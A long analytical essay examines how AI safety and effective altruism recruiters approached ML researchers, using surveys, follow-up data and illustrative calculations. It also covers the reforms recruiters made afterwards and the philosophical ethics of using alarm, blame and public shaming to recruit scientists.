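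A movement's reputation can also affect how people judge later work linked to it. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, including the risk of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought EA might have influenced the wording of the questions, because AI Impacts had received money from an EA fund. A funder's interests are a good reason to read the questions carefully, but they don't show that the answers are wrong.

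### What a campaign can lose without noticing

A small calculation shows how such losses could add up. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose recruiters hold 200 first conversations with researchers, and six people start working on AI safety. Two of them would have done so anyway, so the field gains four. Another 20 people are put off. Each had a 5% chance of entering the field later by some other route and now has none, so the field loses one expected recruit. Each of the 20 also tells the story to five colleagues who had not heard it, and each of these 100 colleagues had a 2% chance of entering the field. If the story halves that chance, the field loses one more expected recruit. Overall, the field gains two people.

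The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Recruits gained | Recruits lost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Recruiters repel 5 people, not 20 | 4 | 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Five of the six recruits would have joined anyway | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The colleagues had a 10% chance of joining, not 2% | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Everyone who hears the story tells 0.8 new people on average | 4 | 6 | −2 |

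The recruiters would report six recruits in every row. In the last row, the 100 colleagues tell 80 people, who tell another 64, and so on until 500 have heard. If each person told one or more new people, the story would keep spreading until everyone had heard it. The row about colleagues' chances of joining is especially relevant to ML, because a researcher's colleagues are often about as qualified for safety work as the researcher.

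On the original assumptions, each repelled listener loses the campaign a tenth of a recruit, so the campaign breaks even if it repels 40 of the 200 people it contacts, or one in five. The only real figure for comparison comes from Gates's pilot, in which two of 28 researchers ended up "actively aggravated". At that rate, the campaign would repel 14 people and still gain more recruits than it lost. But the pilot's researchers had agreed to spend several hours on the subject, and people who get an unwanted email may be less patient.

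The calculation also leaves out good impressions, which can spread too. If 50 satisfied listeners each told two colleagues and raised each colleague's chance of joining from 2% to 3%, the field would gain another recruit on average. The calculation treats everyone as equally important, although a professor who turns against AI safety could discourage students for decades.

Recruiters normally measure only the benefits of their outreach. Arkose asked people whether its calls had sped up their involvement, and CEA tracks how many people reach the later stages of its funnel. These figures are fairly easy to collect because people who get involved tend to stay in touch. To count the people they put off, recruiters would have to find those who stopped answering their emails, and then the colleagues those people talked to.

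### What researchers remembered months later

The best follow-up of ML researchers comes from Gates's 97 interviews. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 of the interviewees answered an email five to six months later, and 42 of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If the other 15 had all said no, the figure would still be 43%.

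The question about lasting effects allowed only a yes or a no, so it didn't record their direction. A researcher could answer yes after becoming more convinced of the danger or after deciding the whole subject was silly. Some people added comments, which Gates found reassuring, and those who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect (correlation 0.49). This suggests that many of the effects were real changes of belief, but it doesn't show which way beliefs changed. Gates also tended not to ask about changes of mind when people seemed frustrated with the interview, so the people most likely to have formed a bad impression are underrepresented in the answers about changes of mind.

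The sample was unusual because fewer than 5% of those invited responded, so the 92 interviews with people chosen from conference submissions would have taken more than 1,800 invitations. However, the invitation didn't mention AI safety, so people who disliked the field had no particular reason to refuse. This makes it more interesting that, in Gates's results, researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments for risk than those who had not. If earlier contact had usually put people off, one would expect the opposite. But people who find the arguments plausible may also be more likely to come across them, and researchers can hear of the field without meeting a recruiter.

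A study of a public talk shows how easily a survey can miss unhappy listeners. About 180 people, most of them probably not ML researchers, came to Harvard in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that 129 people answered a survey before the talk, but only 89 could be matched to an answer afterwards. Of those 89, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it.

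Some of the 40 people who didn't take the second survey may have walked out, and others may not have bothered with it. For the decreases to equal the increases, 23 of the 40 would have had to lower their estimates, with none raising theirs. That seems unlikely, but a smaller group could have left in irritation without anyone knowing. Among the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The survey also had no question about what people thought of the speaker, and someone can accept an argument while disliking the person who made it.

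### Trust among academics in 2025 and 2026

No recent survey seems to ask academics directly whether they trust the AI safety community. The closest evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, nine of them academics, about the possibility that AI will automate AI research and start improving itself very quickly. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised the idea risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier AI company had the impression that academics couldn't discuss such things for fear of losing funding, whereas managers at the companies encouraged it.

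These academics were afraid of their colleagues' reactions. Yet 20 of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and more than three-quarters of the experts in Field's earlier survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many academics may take the subject fairly seriously but keep quiet because they expect others to laugh. A bad reputation could then last after most people had stopped believing it. The interviews are only weak evidence for this, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and the interviewers found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from MATS.

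A much larger survey suggests that existential risk is a low priority for most researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 people, 77% of them in universities or research organisations. When asked in mid-2024 what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 5% named hype. This doesn't measure trust either, and a researcher whose biggest worry is misinformation may still want others to work on preventing extinction. Hype was named by 7% of people in companies and 4% of people in universities, so dislike of exaggerated claims is not limited to academics.

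Support for AI safety also predates most of the recruiting. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of 524 ML researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have higher priority. The broad definition probably raised that figure, since it would cover making ordinary systems more reliable. Still, researchers who want more safety work can be wary of the people who campaign for it.

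### Other causes of the same reputation

No study isolates recruiting style as a cause of academics' distrust, which has several other possible explanations. Field and colleagues attribute the scepticism they found to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and a peer-review culture that rewards criticism. One professor told them that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Researchers trained this way might dismiss talk of an intelligence explosion however politely someone raised it.

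Academics can form a bad opinion of safety advocates from a blog post, without ever meeting a recruiter. According to Transformer, Krueger thought some of the claims on LessWrong led established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure of themselves.

Many AI ethics researchers share Gebru's more basic objection that AI safety draws attention away from existing harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the "distraction argument". Even a polite recruiter would be asking these researchers to work on what they consider the wrong problem.

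Public controversies also reached far more people than any recruiter did. FTX collapsed in late 2022, and in 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. The same year, prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics accused some signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others of ignoring humanitarian and environmental harms. An academic who now distrusts AI safety could easily be thinking of these events.

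They can't explain everything, though. Hawking published his essay in the first half of 2022, before any of them, and mathematicians at his university were already calling EA a cult. This doesn't prove that recruiters were to blame, since the mathematicians may have disliked EA's ideas or its custom of asking people to pledge part of their income. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare similar departments where recruiters had behaved differently, and ask people who had never met a recruiter what they had heard and from whom. Hawking thought that researchers could find out at least some of this.

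### Evidence that the damage faded

By 2025 AI safety was attracting students in large numbers. Saphra told Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. Growth this fast would be surprising if bad recruiting had done serious and general damage to the field's reputation.

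The growth in applications to MATS doesn't show that there was no damage, because nobody knows how many people would have applied otherwise. If a bad reputation had put off a third of potential applicants, a thirtyfold increase would have become a twentyfold one, and MATS would still have been overwhelmed. Applicants to a training programme are mostly near the start of their careers, so their numbers are weak evidence about professors. Some may have applied mainly because safety research had become a well-paid career.

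More senior people spoke up in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,324 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A few years earlier, colleagues at one company's AI lab had considered it rude to mention the dangers of advanced AI over lunch.

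The signatories are not a sample of academics, however, and several already worked on safety. The letter never mentions extinction. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so many employees could sign without going against their employer. The letter is good evidence that concern about advanced AI had become respectable inside these companies, but it doesn't show what the signatories thought of the people who had tried to recruit them.

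Their comments suggest why they signed. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI systems could do. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and said its progress kept surprising her, however often she revised her predictions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise traced the momentum for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities. Rapid progress probably did much more to change opinions than any improvement in recruiting, because researchers who once found the arguments far-fetched could now see for themselves what the systems could do.

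A reader of Hawking's essay had predicted something similar for EA as a whole, arguing that excellent work would answer almost every complaint about spending and style. Another reader thought AI safety was a harder case because nobody gets much feedback on whether research will prevent a catastrophe, so researchers trying to impress outsiders might choose impressive projects over useful ones. That is a real danger, but sceptical academics have little except the work they can see by which to judge the field.

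### Where it may have lasted

Some of the damage seems to have been to the name "effective altruism" more than to the ideas. The friend of Hawking's never joined EA because she couldn't half-join, but she still asked herself what an effective altruist would do when she faced a big ethical question, and she was curious to hear more about AI. Someone like her might have found a group devoted only to AI safety more welcoming. The Cambridge organiser had also become more comfortable with groups built around a single problem, which people can join without adopting a new identity. But a new name helps only until people connect it with the old one, and critics can insult anyone who worries about AI as a "doomer", even if they have nothing to do with EA.

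Senior academics are the other group in which a bad impression might have lasted. Hobbhahn found them the most dismissive, and several people have told similar stories. Gates's data don't really support this. Age made little difference to whether researchers accepted the arguments for risk, and those who rejected them were, if anything, a couple of years younger. Researchers who were cited more or worked at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. However, a 2022 survey by AI Impacts found that people early in their careers were more concerned. Neither source measured what researchers thought of recruiters, and both predate most of the controversies.

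Even if professors were no more hostile than anyone else, their opinions would matter for longer. Most undergraduates who heard jokes about AI safety being a cult in 2022 have graduated, and the students who replaced them were still in school when ChatGPT came out. A professor who heard them at 45 could still be choosing doctoral students in the 2040s.

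## What recruiters changed after the criticism

Prominent people in AI safety have made some of the same complaints as the researchers they hoped to recruit. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported on interviews with 17 safety experts for FAR.AI. When McLean asked about the community's mistakes, nine said it had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments and eight said it was too insular. Two of the eight wanted more contact with academia. Another two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)", which they thought deterred newcomers and gave "culty vibes". Four of the 17 said some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird. David Krueger, by contrast, thought the community was too timid about saying AI might take over.

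Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but McLean spoke to nobody from there, and everyone in the sample took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. McLean's list of main mistakes doesn't include lavish spending or making researchers feel guilty. These insiders had noticed that the field put people off, but they mostly blamed its arguments and isolation rather than how recruiters treated people.

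Recruiters changed several things after 2022, but they seldom said they were responding to complaints. The collapse of FTX and the rapid progress of AI gave them other reasons to change.

### Technical work first

ML researchers had complained about philosophical arguments and an emphasis on extinction. Hobbhahn advised recruiters to start with technical problems instead. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns found that researchers preferred technical readings.

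An organiser who had handled marketing for Columbia's EA group made a similar case for student clubs. One of the group's posters, which invited students to talk about AI, drew applicants but not the talented ML students the group wanted, who probably cared more about building their careers than about philosophical discussion. The organiser suggested copying ML @ Berkeley, a club whose 50 members each spent 15 hours a week on courses and research projects. It paid nobody and accepted about 7% of applicants. Organisers at the University of Southern California were already trying something similar, with a course that combined existential risk and technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong ML backgrounds in its first semester. That shows demand for the course, but not whether the students thought better of AI safety afterwards or went on to work on it.

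Oxford's AI safety group ran research projects too, but only for students who had finished a reading course. One of its organisers said ML students were so keen to get research experience that, without this requirement, the group might have ended up training people mainly interested in capabilities. The Columbia organiser replied that a club could find out who cared about safety during a preliminary technical course. The organiser suggested that, even in a club built around technical skills, members' attitudes might then change mostly through talking about AI risk at socials and having dinner with safety researchers.

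### Training and vetting student organisers

Hawking had described organisers who read from scripts and ignored objections, and Banerjee complained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that student groups reasoned badly. The head of CEA's university groups team told Banerjee that CEA had been aware of such problems for a while. CEA interviewed students who wanted to run a group and put counterarguments to them. One of the most common reasons for turning a group away was that its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without really understanding them. It told those students to read the main arguments and apply again.

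In late 2023 CEA merged its training for new and established groups into one three-week mentorship programme. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reported that 189 organisers from 34 countries took part in 2024. In the autumn round, CEA accepted 66 of the 85 groups that applied. Organisers who came to a retreat that January said they were very likely to recommend it.

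These figures show how many organisers CEA trained and how much the organisers enjoyed a retreat, but not whether members of their groups felt less pressure. CEA put less than a third of one person's time into evaluating its programmes, although this was more than before.

In December 2024 CEA dropped its next winter retreat for organisers. In *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, the Uni Groups Team (2024) said that it wanted to concentrate on mentoring and still thought the retreat was relatively valuable. The decision therefore does not seem to have been a concession to Banerjee, who had called retreats manipulative.

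Training can't do much about an organiser's incentives. Harri Besceli, who ran CEA's grants programme for local groups from 2018 to 2021, recalls in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026) judging grants mainly by looking for members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. Besceli now considers this a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong incentive to push people towards careers CEA would recognise, whether or not those people agreed. Many organisers also gave one-to-one career advice, and Besceli would be wary of sending students to a university careers adviser whose job depended on which careers the students chose.

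This supports the earlier second-hand report of an organiser whose funding depended on career changes. It also weakens James's suggestion that the problem was overstretched organisers rather than targets. Besceli couldn't say how much the incentive had affected organisers' behaviour, and only suspected that funders still judged groups this way.

Besceli also argues that social dynamics explain much of the agreement within EA better than open inquiry does. People who share its principles but doubt its usual conclusions feel that they belong less and look like weaker job candidates, so they gradually leave. CEA has tried to counter this, for example with a contest for the best criticism of EA, but Besceli regards such measures as partial fixes to a system that encourages agreement.

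CEA's head of growth replied that a question helps no one unless people act on it, and that CEA needs some way to measure whether they do. The essay offers little data.

One reader did make that point, citing a survey in which EA members' overall satisfaction stayed stable up to 2024. Another reader noted that CEA's current growth strategy began too late to affect those answers. A survey of members would also tend to miss people who had already drifted away, the group Besceli was most worried about.

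### Paying organisers less

The complaint about money led to the clearest change. In late 2023 CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new EA groups, saying the money could do more good elsewhere. A year later Open Philanthropy stopped offering them to undergraduates in every kind of group it funded, including AI safety groups. Rose amended the policy in January 2025 so that graduate students running groups outside EA could still receive stipends, partly because paying them was "less unconventional". That reason, and Open Philanthropy's finding that other students often disliked the stipends, suggest that the oddness of paying undergraduates influenced the decision to stop.

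Groups still get money for expenses, but the sums can be modest. Between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, or about $2,350 each, for expenses such as snacks, banners and books. Kairos gives each AI safety group $500 to start and bases later funding on a budget that organisers draw up with a mentor. Spending on residential workshops continues, so a student may still get a free trip.

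Ending undergraduate pay doesn't seem to have left AI safety groups short of organisers. In 2024, people from 31 groups were accepted into the programme that became Kairos's, and by autumn 2025 Kairos was supporting 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's programme in between. They also don't measure whether students now trust organisers more.

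### Separating AI safety from effective altruism

Some students were interested in AI safety but didn't want to join EA. Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund separate AI safety groups since 2022, before FTX collapsed. In February 2024 CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias to support such groups, and that August he and Neav Topaz left to run the work independently as Kairos. The CEA Groups Team explained that AI safety groups had asked for support and that CEA wanted to stay focused on EA's principles. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, cited the extreme growth in public interest in AI safety. The rise of AI therefore seems to explain AI safety groups' separation from EA better than complaints about recruiters do, though FTX also gave people a reason to avoid EA's name.

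In the Netherlands, the number of students who completed an introductory EA course fell from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, while organisers noticed more interest in AI safety.

AI safety groups differ in their ties to EA. At Oxford, OAISI started as a team within a student AI society and became independent in summer 2024. But EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary still shared most of their operations, according to *Growing together*, their joint report on 2024. A Hungarian student who chose the AI safety group to avoid EA might have dealt with the same people anyway.

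A separate group also doesn't guarantee that members will change careers. UBC AI Safety, a group at the University of British Columbia, attracted more than 50 participants and 12 student leaders, but its founders reported only modest effects on careers.

### Whether recruiting only for AI is more honest

EA groups officially ask members to compare causes and choose the one where they can do most good, while AI safety groups have already chosen. One EA writer argued that moving from the first approach to the second loses something important, because someone might do more good by working on animal welfare, and a movement that stops comparing causes can't discover that it was wrong about AI. The writer also worried that people who never discuss what they are trying to achieve will struggle to tell which AI safety work matters. To illustrate the change, the writer described a lightly fictionalised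 retreat held by a former EA group with a new, neutral name, where almost every session was about AI.

The writer acknowledged a strong reply, that community builders had long measured their success largely by how many people moved into AI careers and were perhaps now just being open about it. The writer was not persuaded, because the original aim was for people to do the most good, and how they chose mattered.

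Besceli, also a critic of CEA, thinks it is "more honest" for recruiters who want people to work on AI safety to recruit for it directly. One reader of Besceli's essay saw nothing wrong with EA doing this recruiting itself, and compared it to a science teacher encouraging students to become climate scientists. Another objected that the arguments for AI catastrophe are nowhere near as well established as climate science.

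Besceli's position seems more convincing, at least for recruitment. A student who walks into an AI safety club knows what its organisers have concluded. Banerjee's group was officially open to any cause, but he still faced pressure to choose AI safety. An organiser in Britain knew many young EA members who didn't believe the case for AI safety but felt obliged to work on it. Such students were free to choose a cause mainly in theory. The argument matters less for ML researchers, because recruiters have nearly always approached them about AI.

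### Outreach by established researchers

Established researchers can answer the complaint about insularity by inviting their peers to events, as some did with the 2023 Alignment Workshops. In 2025, AI scientists from several countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), builds on an international report that Yoshua Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. It argues that investment in safety research needs to grow faster to keep pace with commercial progress in AI. A professor can use such a document to find a research topic without joining a community or reading a forum.

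Attendance at these events doesn't show whether sceptics came away with a better opinion of the field. Relying on prominent researchers also has a drawback, since many of them work for frontier AI companies. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the safety community was already too close to those companies, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wanted more independent voices from places such as academia.

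### Arkose's calls, and why they stopped

With its one-to-one calls, Arkose addressed the complaint that recruiters were inexperienced and followed a standard pitch. Staff filtered authors at three leading ML conferences to find those most likely to benefit, and emails to them led to 179 of the 311 calls.

Arkose published more about its results than most recruiters. Of the people it spoke to, 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those, or roughly 126 people, said their first call had sped up their involvement. Even if the call helped none of the others, that is about 40% of everyone Arkose spoke to. The typical effect was modest. When 115 people had given feedback, the most common estimate, from 42 of them, was that the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months. Three people reported a significant change of direction. Arkose had no comparison group, so some of these researchers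 may have been about to get involved anyway.

Before it closed in 2025, Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls. Several funders said it nearly met their standards, but none provided the money. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than 1,000 times that amount to the field that year.

Funders gave Arkose little explanation, but its staff guessed that one reason might be the risk of putting senior researchers off AI safety. If so, worries about bad outreach helped to end one of the more careful outreach efforts. One reader of the closing announcement didn't know of any other organisation doing the same work. Gates went on to plan the content of FAR.AI's events, according to FAR.AI's profile page, *Vael Gates*.

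### MATS and the fear of growing too fast

Other critics worried mainly that a mass movement would produce more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, train people who then worked on AI capabilities, and fill the field with newcomers who deferred to its leaders. In May 2023 Ryan Kidd of MATS called these concerns real and explained how MATS dealt with them.

Kidd pointed out that three alumni had started teams or organisations that could offer jobs to others. MATS paid less than an industry internship and asked applicants to engage with difficult safety questions, to discourage people who mainly wanted an AI career. Most participants were already graduate students in technical subjects, so Kidd thought they would probably have worked in AI anyway. To discourage deference, MATS had participants write a plan explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help. It also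 told them to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors thought.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a later survey, reported that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment or the control of AI systems. Only one said they worked on capabilities. But fewer than half of alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment or control, the share among all alumni would be about 36%. The worry about jobs also looks justified. More than a quarter of those who replied were doing alignment research independently, which may or may not have been their first choice. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out.

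By then Kidd wanted the field to grow much faster. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argued that frontier AI companies had kept expanding while safety funders held new organisations back for fear of lowering standards. He thought programmes could stay selective, as MATS had. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

A critic replied that more applicants meant more people who wanted a prestigious, well-paid job in ML and had learned how to look suitable. A low acceptance rate can't settle this disagreement, because it measures the share of applicants MATS turned away, not the motives of those it accepted.

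### When the main reason drops out

The same critic said that by the end of the programme, half of MATS participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience, but neither of them gave a count. Kidd did agree that participants probably spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than they had three years earlier. He considered that a good thing, and said that workshops on strategy had attracted little interest.

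The EA writer who defended free choice of cause had also met several people who had finished a popular introductory course from the training organisation BlueDot and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. An accessible reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before the dangers the writer considered most serious. The writer thought that some successful organisations avoided talking about human extinction for fear of driving away talented people.

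These are anecdotes, but they show how the reforms could create a new problem. Researchers complained that recruiters talked too much about extinction, which gave recruiters a reason to mention it later or not at all. Someone who joins a project on reliable AI and then learns that the organisers mainly hoped to prevent extinction may feel more manipulated than someone who heard an awkward speech about extinction at the start. Technical outreach was meant to overcome researchers' suspicion, and this discovery could confirm it, apart from any ethical objection to withholding one's main reason.

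Recruiters can start with technical work without hiding their purpose. Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* advertised advice for people who wanted to start AI safety research and described the organisation's mission as making advanced AI safer. Arkose's staff then raised catastrophic risk on the first call.

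## Whether moral urgency is a fair way to recruit scientists

Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to tell the people building it, and would naturally sound worried. Whether this is a fair way to recruit depends on how they use that worry.

Suppose a recruiter meets a doctoral student who has found a cheaper way to train language models. The recruiter could give a moral reason for concern, such as that the method might help companies build dangerous systems sooner. They could express alarm by saying that this prospect frightens them. They could blame the student for continuing the work. Or they could use guilt or social exclusion to make the student stop, for example by hinting that the group will shun anyone who does such work. The student may hear blame when the recruiter only meant to give a reason, which probably explains some complaints about moral pressure.

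### Giving a reason and sounding alarmed

Giving a moral reason is the easiest of these practices to defend, and it needs little pressure. For example, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. It then asks readers who disagree which premise they reject. A researcher can answer in a sentence, or accept the argument without feeling accused.

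A recruiter who gives reasons can still mislead people by choosing those reasons selectively. For example, a recruiter might quote the most alarming estimates from company leaders without mentioning the many experts who think the risk is overstated. That gives a slanted picture even if nothing the recruiter says is false.

It is harder to judge whether recruiting by alarm is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics people commonly call manipulative, including heightening someone's fear to change their mind. But few philosophers think every appeal to emotion is manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking, for instance, don't obviously manipulate anyone. According to one group of theories, manipulation means trying to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Fear fits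 the situation if the danger is real, so people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about whether a frightening talk is manipulative.

The political theorist Keith Dowding says that persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Recruiters can meet this condition without settling how dangerous AI is. A frightened recruiter who admits to being frightened meets it, but a calm organiser who appeals to fear because it gets people to attend retreats does not.

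Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people in AI safety more often make the opposite mistake of understating their concern. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed, so someone who treats fear of extinction as shameful encourages others to do the same. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, in a process that could start within three years.

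Soares also thinks that timid messages make people suspicious. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be more explicit about extinction. He asks why they were proposing annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. After the bill was vetoed, a friend who had helped write it concluded instead that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares acknowledges that the evidence fit both views. His point also applies to recruiters who don't mention extinction.

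Some philosophical work supports Soares. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in which a person tries too hard to influence others. The opposite vice is to say too little, as when someone lets a drunk friend drive home, and Soares is in effect accusing his colleagues of it.

Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes mainly from early readers of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares says that this evidence is partly filtered and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. His results are therefore encouraging for anyone who wants to warn officials, but they are little evidence of how ML researchers would react.

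One of his suggestions could also go badly with researchers. He recommends asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the field's most cited researchers don't. This is a fair question for a politician, who has to rely on experts. An ML professor may have a good answer, and a recruiter who asks the question rhetorically invites the professor to distrust their own judgement instead of explaining it.

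One LessWrong commenter on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* thought courageous statements were those that left the listener free to disagree. Another thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to people who don't find it so. Soares partly anticipated this. By courage he means being frank about the content, and he accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant can cause a backlash. A recruiter could therefore follow his advice by calmly saying that AI might kill everyone, then asking what the researcher thinks.

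### Blaming the listener

Blame needs more justification than alarm, because it is a judgement about a particular person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), blame should be proportionate to the wrong and based on adequate evidence, even when the person knew the risk and could have acted differently. A recruiter who has just met a researcher seldom knows what the researcher has read, whether they have considered the risk, or how free they are to change projects, but could find out by asking.

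Philosophers say that a person can lack the standing to blame someone even when the blame is deserved. The usual examples are meddlers, hypocrites and people who took part in the wrong themselves. The charge of meddling is weak here, because a company's neighbours are entitled to ask about its work if that work really might kill them.

Hypocrisy is a more serious charge, because many prominent safety researchers work for frontier AI companies. If one of them tells a doctoral student that capabilities research is reckless, the student could fairly reply, "Who are you to blame me?" The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that someone who says this disputes the critic's right to make the criticism, not whether it is sound. R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites violate equality by protecting themselves from blame while exposing other people to it. On Ori Herstein's account, the student may ignore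 the demand to stop without considering its merits. But if the research is dangerous, the student still has whatever reason to stop they already had.

The safety researcher might answer that their own job does more good than harm. That defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it should be willing to hear a similar one from the student. Criticizing the student would be especially awkward if the researcher's company had paid for the student's work or planned to use it. Cohen's examples of critics too involved to complain include people who gave the wrongdoer the means.

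Employees of frontier AI companies can avoid hypocrisy by asking for rules that would also bind them. A driver can support a lower speed limit without slowing down first, as long as they don't berate other drivers for driving at the same speed. The employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development were in much the same position, since they wanted ways to slow the whole field and didn't blame researchers elsewhere.

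Academics would also be unwise to ignore everything that compromised people say. Some philosophers doubt that hypocrisy is a good reason to dismiss blame, and employees of these companies often know the most about what their models can do. An academic can take an Anthropic researcher's warning seriously and still refuse to be scolded by them.

Gary Watson describes a subtler obstacle to blaming someone, the thought that one might have done the same in their circumstances. He was writing about a murderer with a terrible childhood, but the thought applies to much milder cases. A safety researcher who found the field by luck, as Hobbhahn did when someone gave him a book, has a good reason to be patient with people who haven't found it.

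### Using shame and exclusion

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller defends much harsher treatment. Replying to Soares, he argued that technical warnings are not enough and that people must morally stigmatise those who build advanced AI, including safety staff at AI companies. He wanted them to feel intense shame and lose their friends. He said they could then redeem themselves by exposing what their employers were doing and joining the campaign against superintelligence.

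Miller's best argument is that people seem insincere when they say AI companies are endangering their children, then chat amiably with the companies' staff at parties. Parents who believed this about someone would denounce that person. Miller also thought that a decade of friendly persuasion had failed. Campaigners can't match the companies' salaries, but they might be able to make the jobs less prestigious.

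Philosophers don't rule this out completely. If someone is doing something seriously immoral, making them feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Most also accept that manipulation can be justified when it prevents a great harm, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb, whereas Miller and many of the people he wants to shame disagree about whether their work will cause great harm.

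Billingham and Parr, in *Enforcing Social Norms*, offer a more detailed way to judge public shaming, by which they mean public moral criticism of someone who has broken a social norm. They think it needs to meet five conditions:

- Its costs are not excessive compared with the good it does.
- No less harmful method would work as well.
- It respects the person's privacy.
- It isn't abusive.
- It lets the person return to the community.

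Part of their account helps Miller's case. They argue that someone can be highly liable for contributing to a practice that does great harm, even if that person's share is small. They also accept that shaming that breaks these conditions could be justified if it were needed to avoid a catastrophe, though they suspect such cases are rare. Miller's offer of redemption at least gives people a way back. But he also called them evil and traitors to the human species, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on abuse.

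Billingham and Parr's account also covers only norms that already exist. They deliberately set aside attempts to create new norms as more complicated. Miller is making such an attempt, since ML has no general norm against capabilities research. One complication is that a researcher who has followed every rule their colleagues recognise could not have expected to be shamed for their work.

Other philosophers are more sceptical. *Public Shaming as Moral Self-Defence* mentions a view that public shaming is always disrespectful because it presents people as unworthy of joining in normal social life as moral equals. *The Ethics of Social Punishment* adds the practical problems of establishing guilt, keeping the punishment proportionate and deciding who has the authority to punish. Angry people on social media lack the procedures that courts have for handling these problems.

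Some of Miller's critics shared his moral judgement but thought his tactics would fail. One argued that calling people evil forces onlookers to decide which side is bad or foolish. The critic suggested that shaming meat-eaters may work in parts of India where most people are already vegetarian, but that militant vegans elsewhere have used up goodwill they needed to grow their movement. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI and only need to realise that they are the majority. His critic acknowledged a poll in which 55% of Americans said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. But someone can want more caution without thinking that AI researchers are evil. The critic also pointed out that the public looks to leading AI scientists to judge whether the danger is real, so a campaign against them could damage its own best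 evidence.

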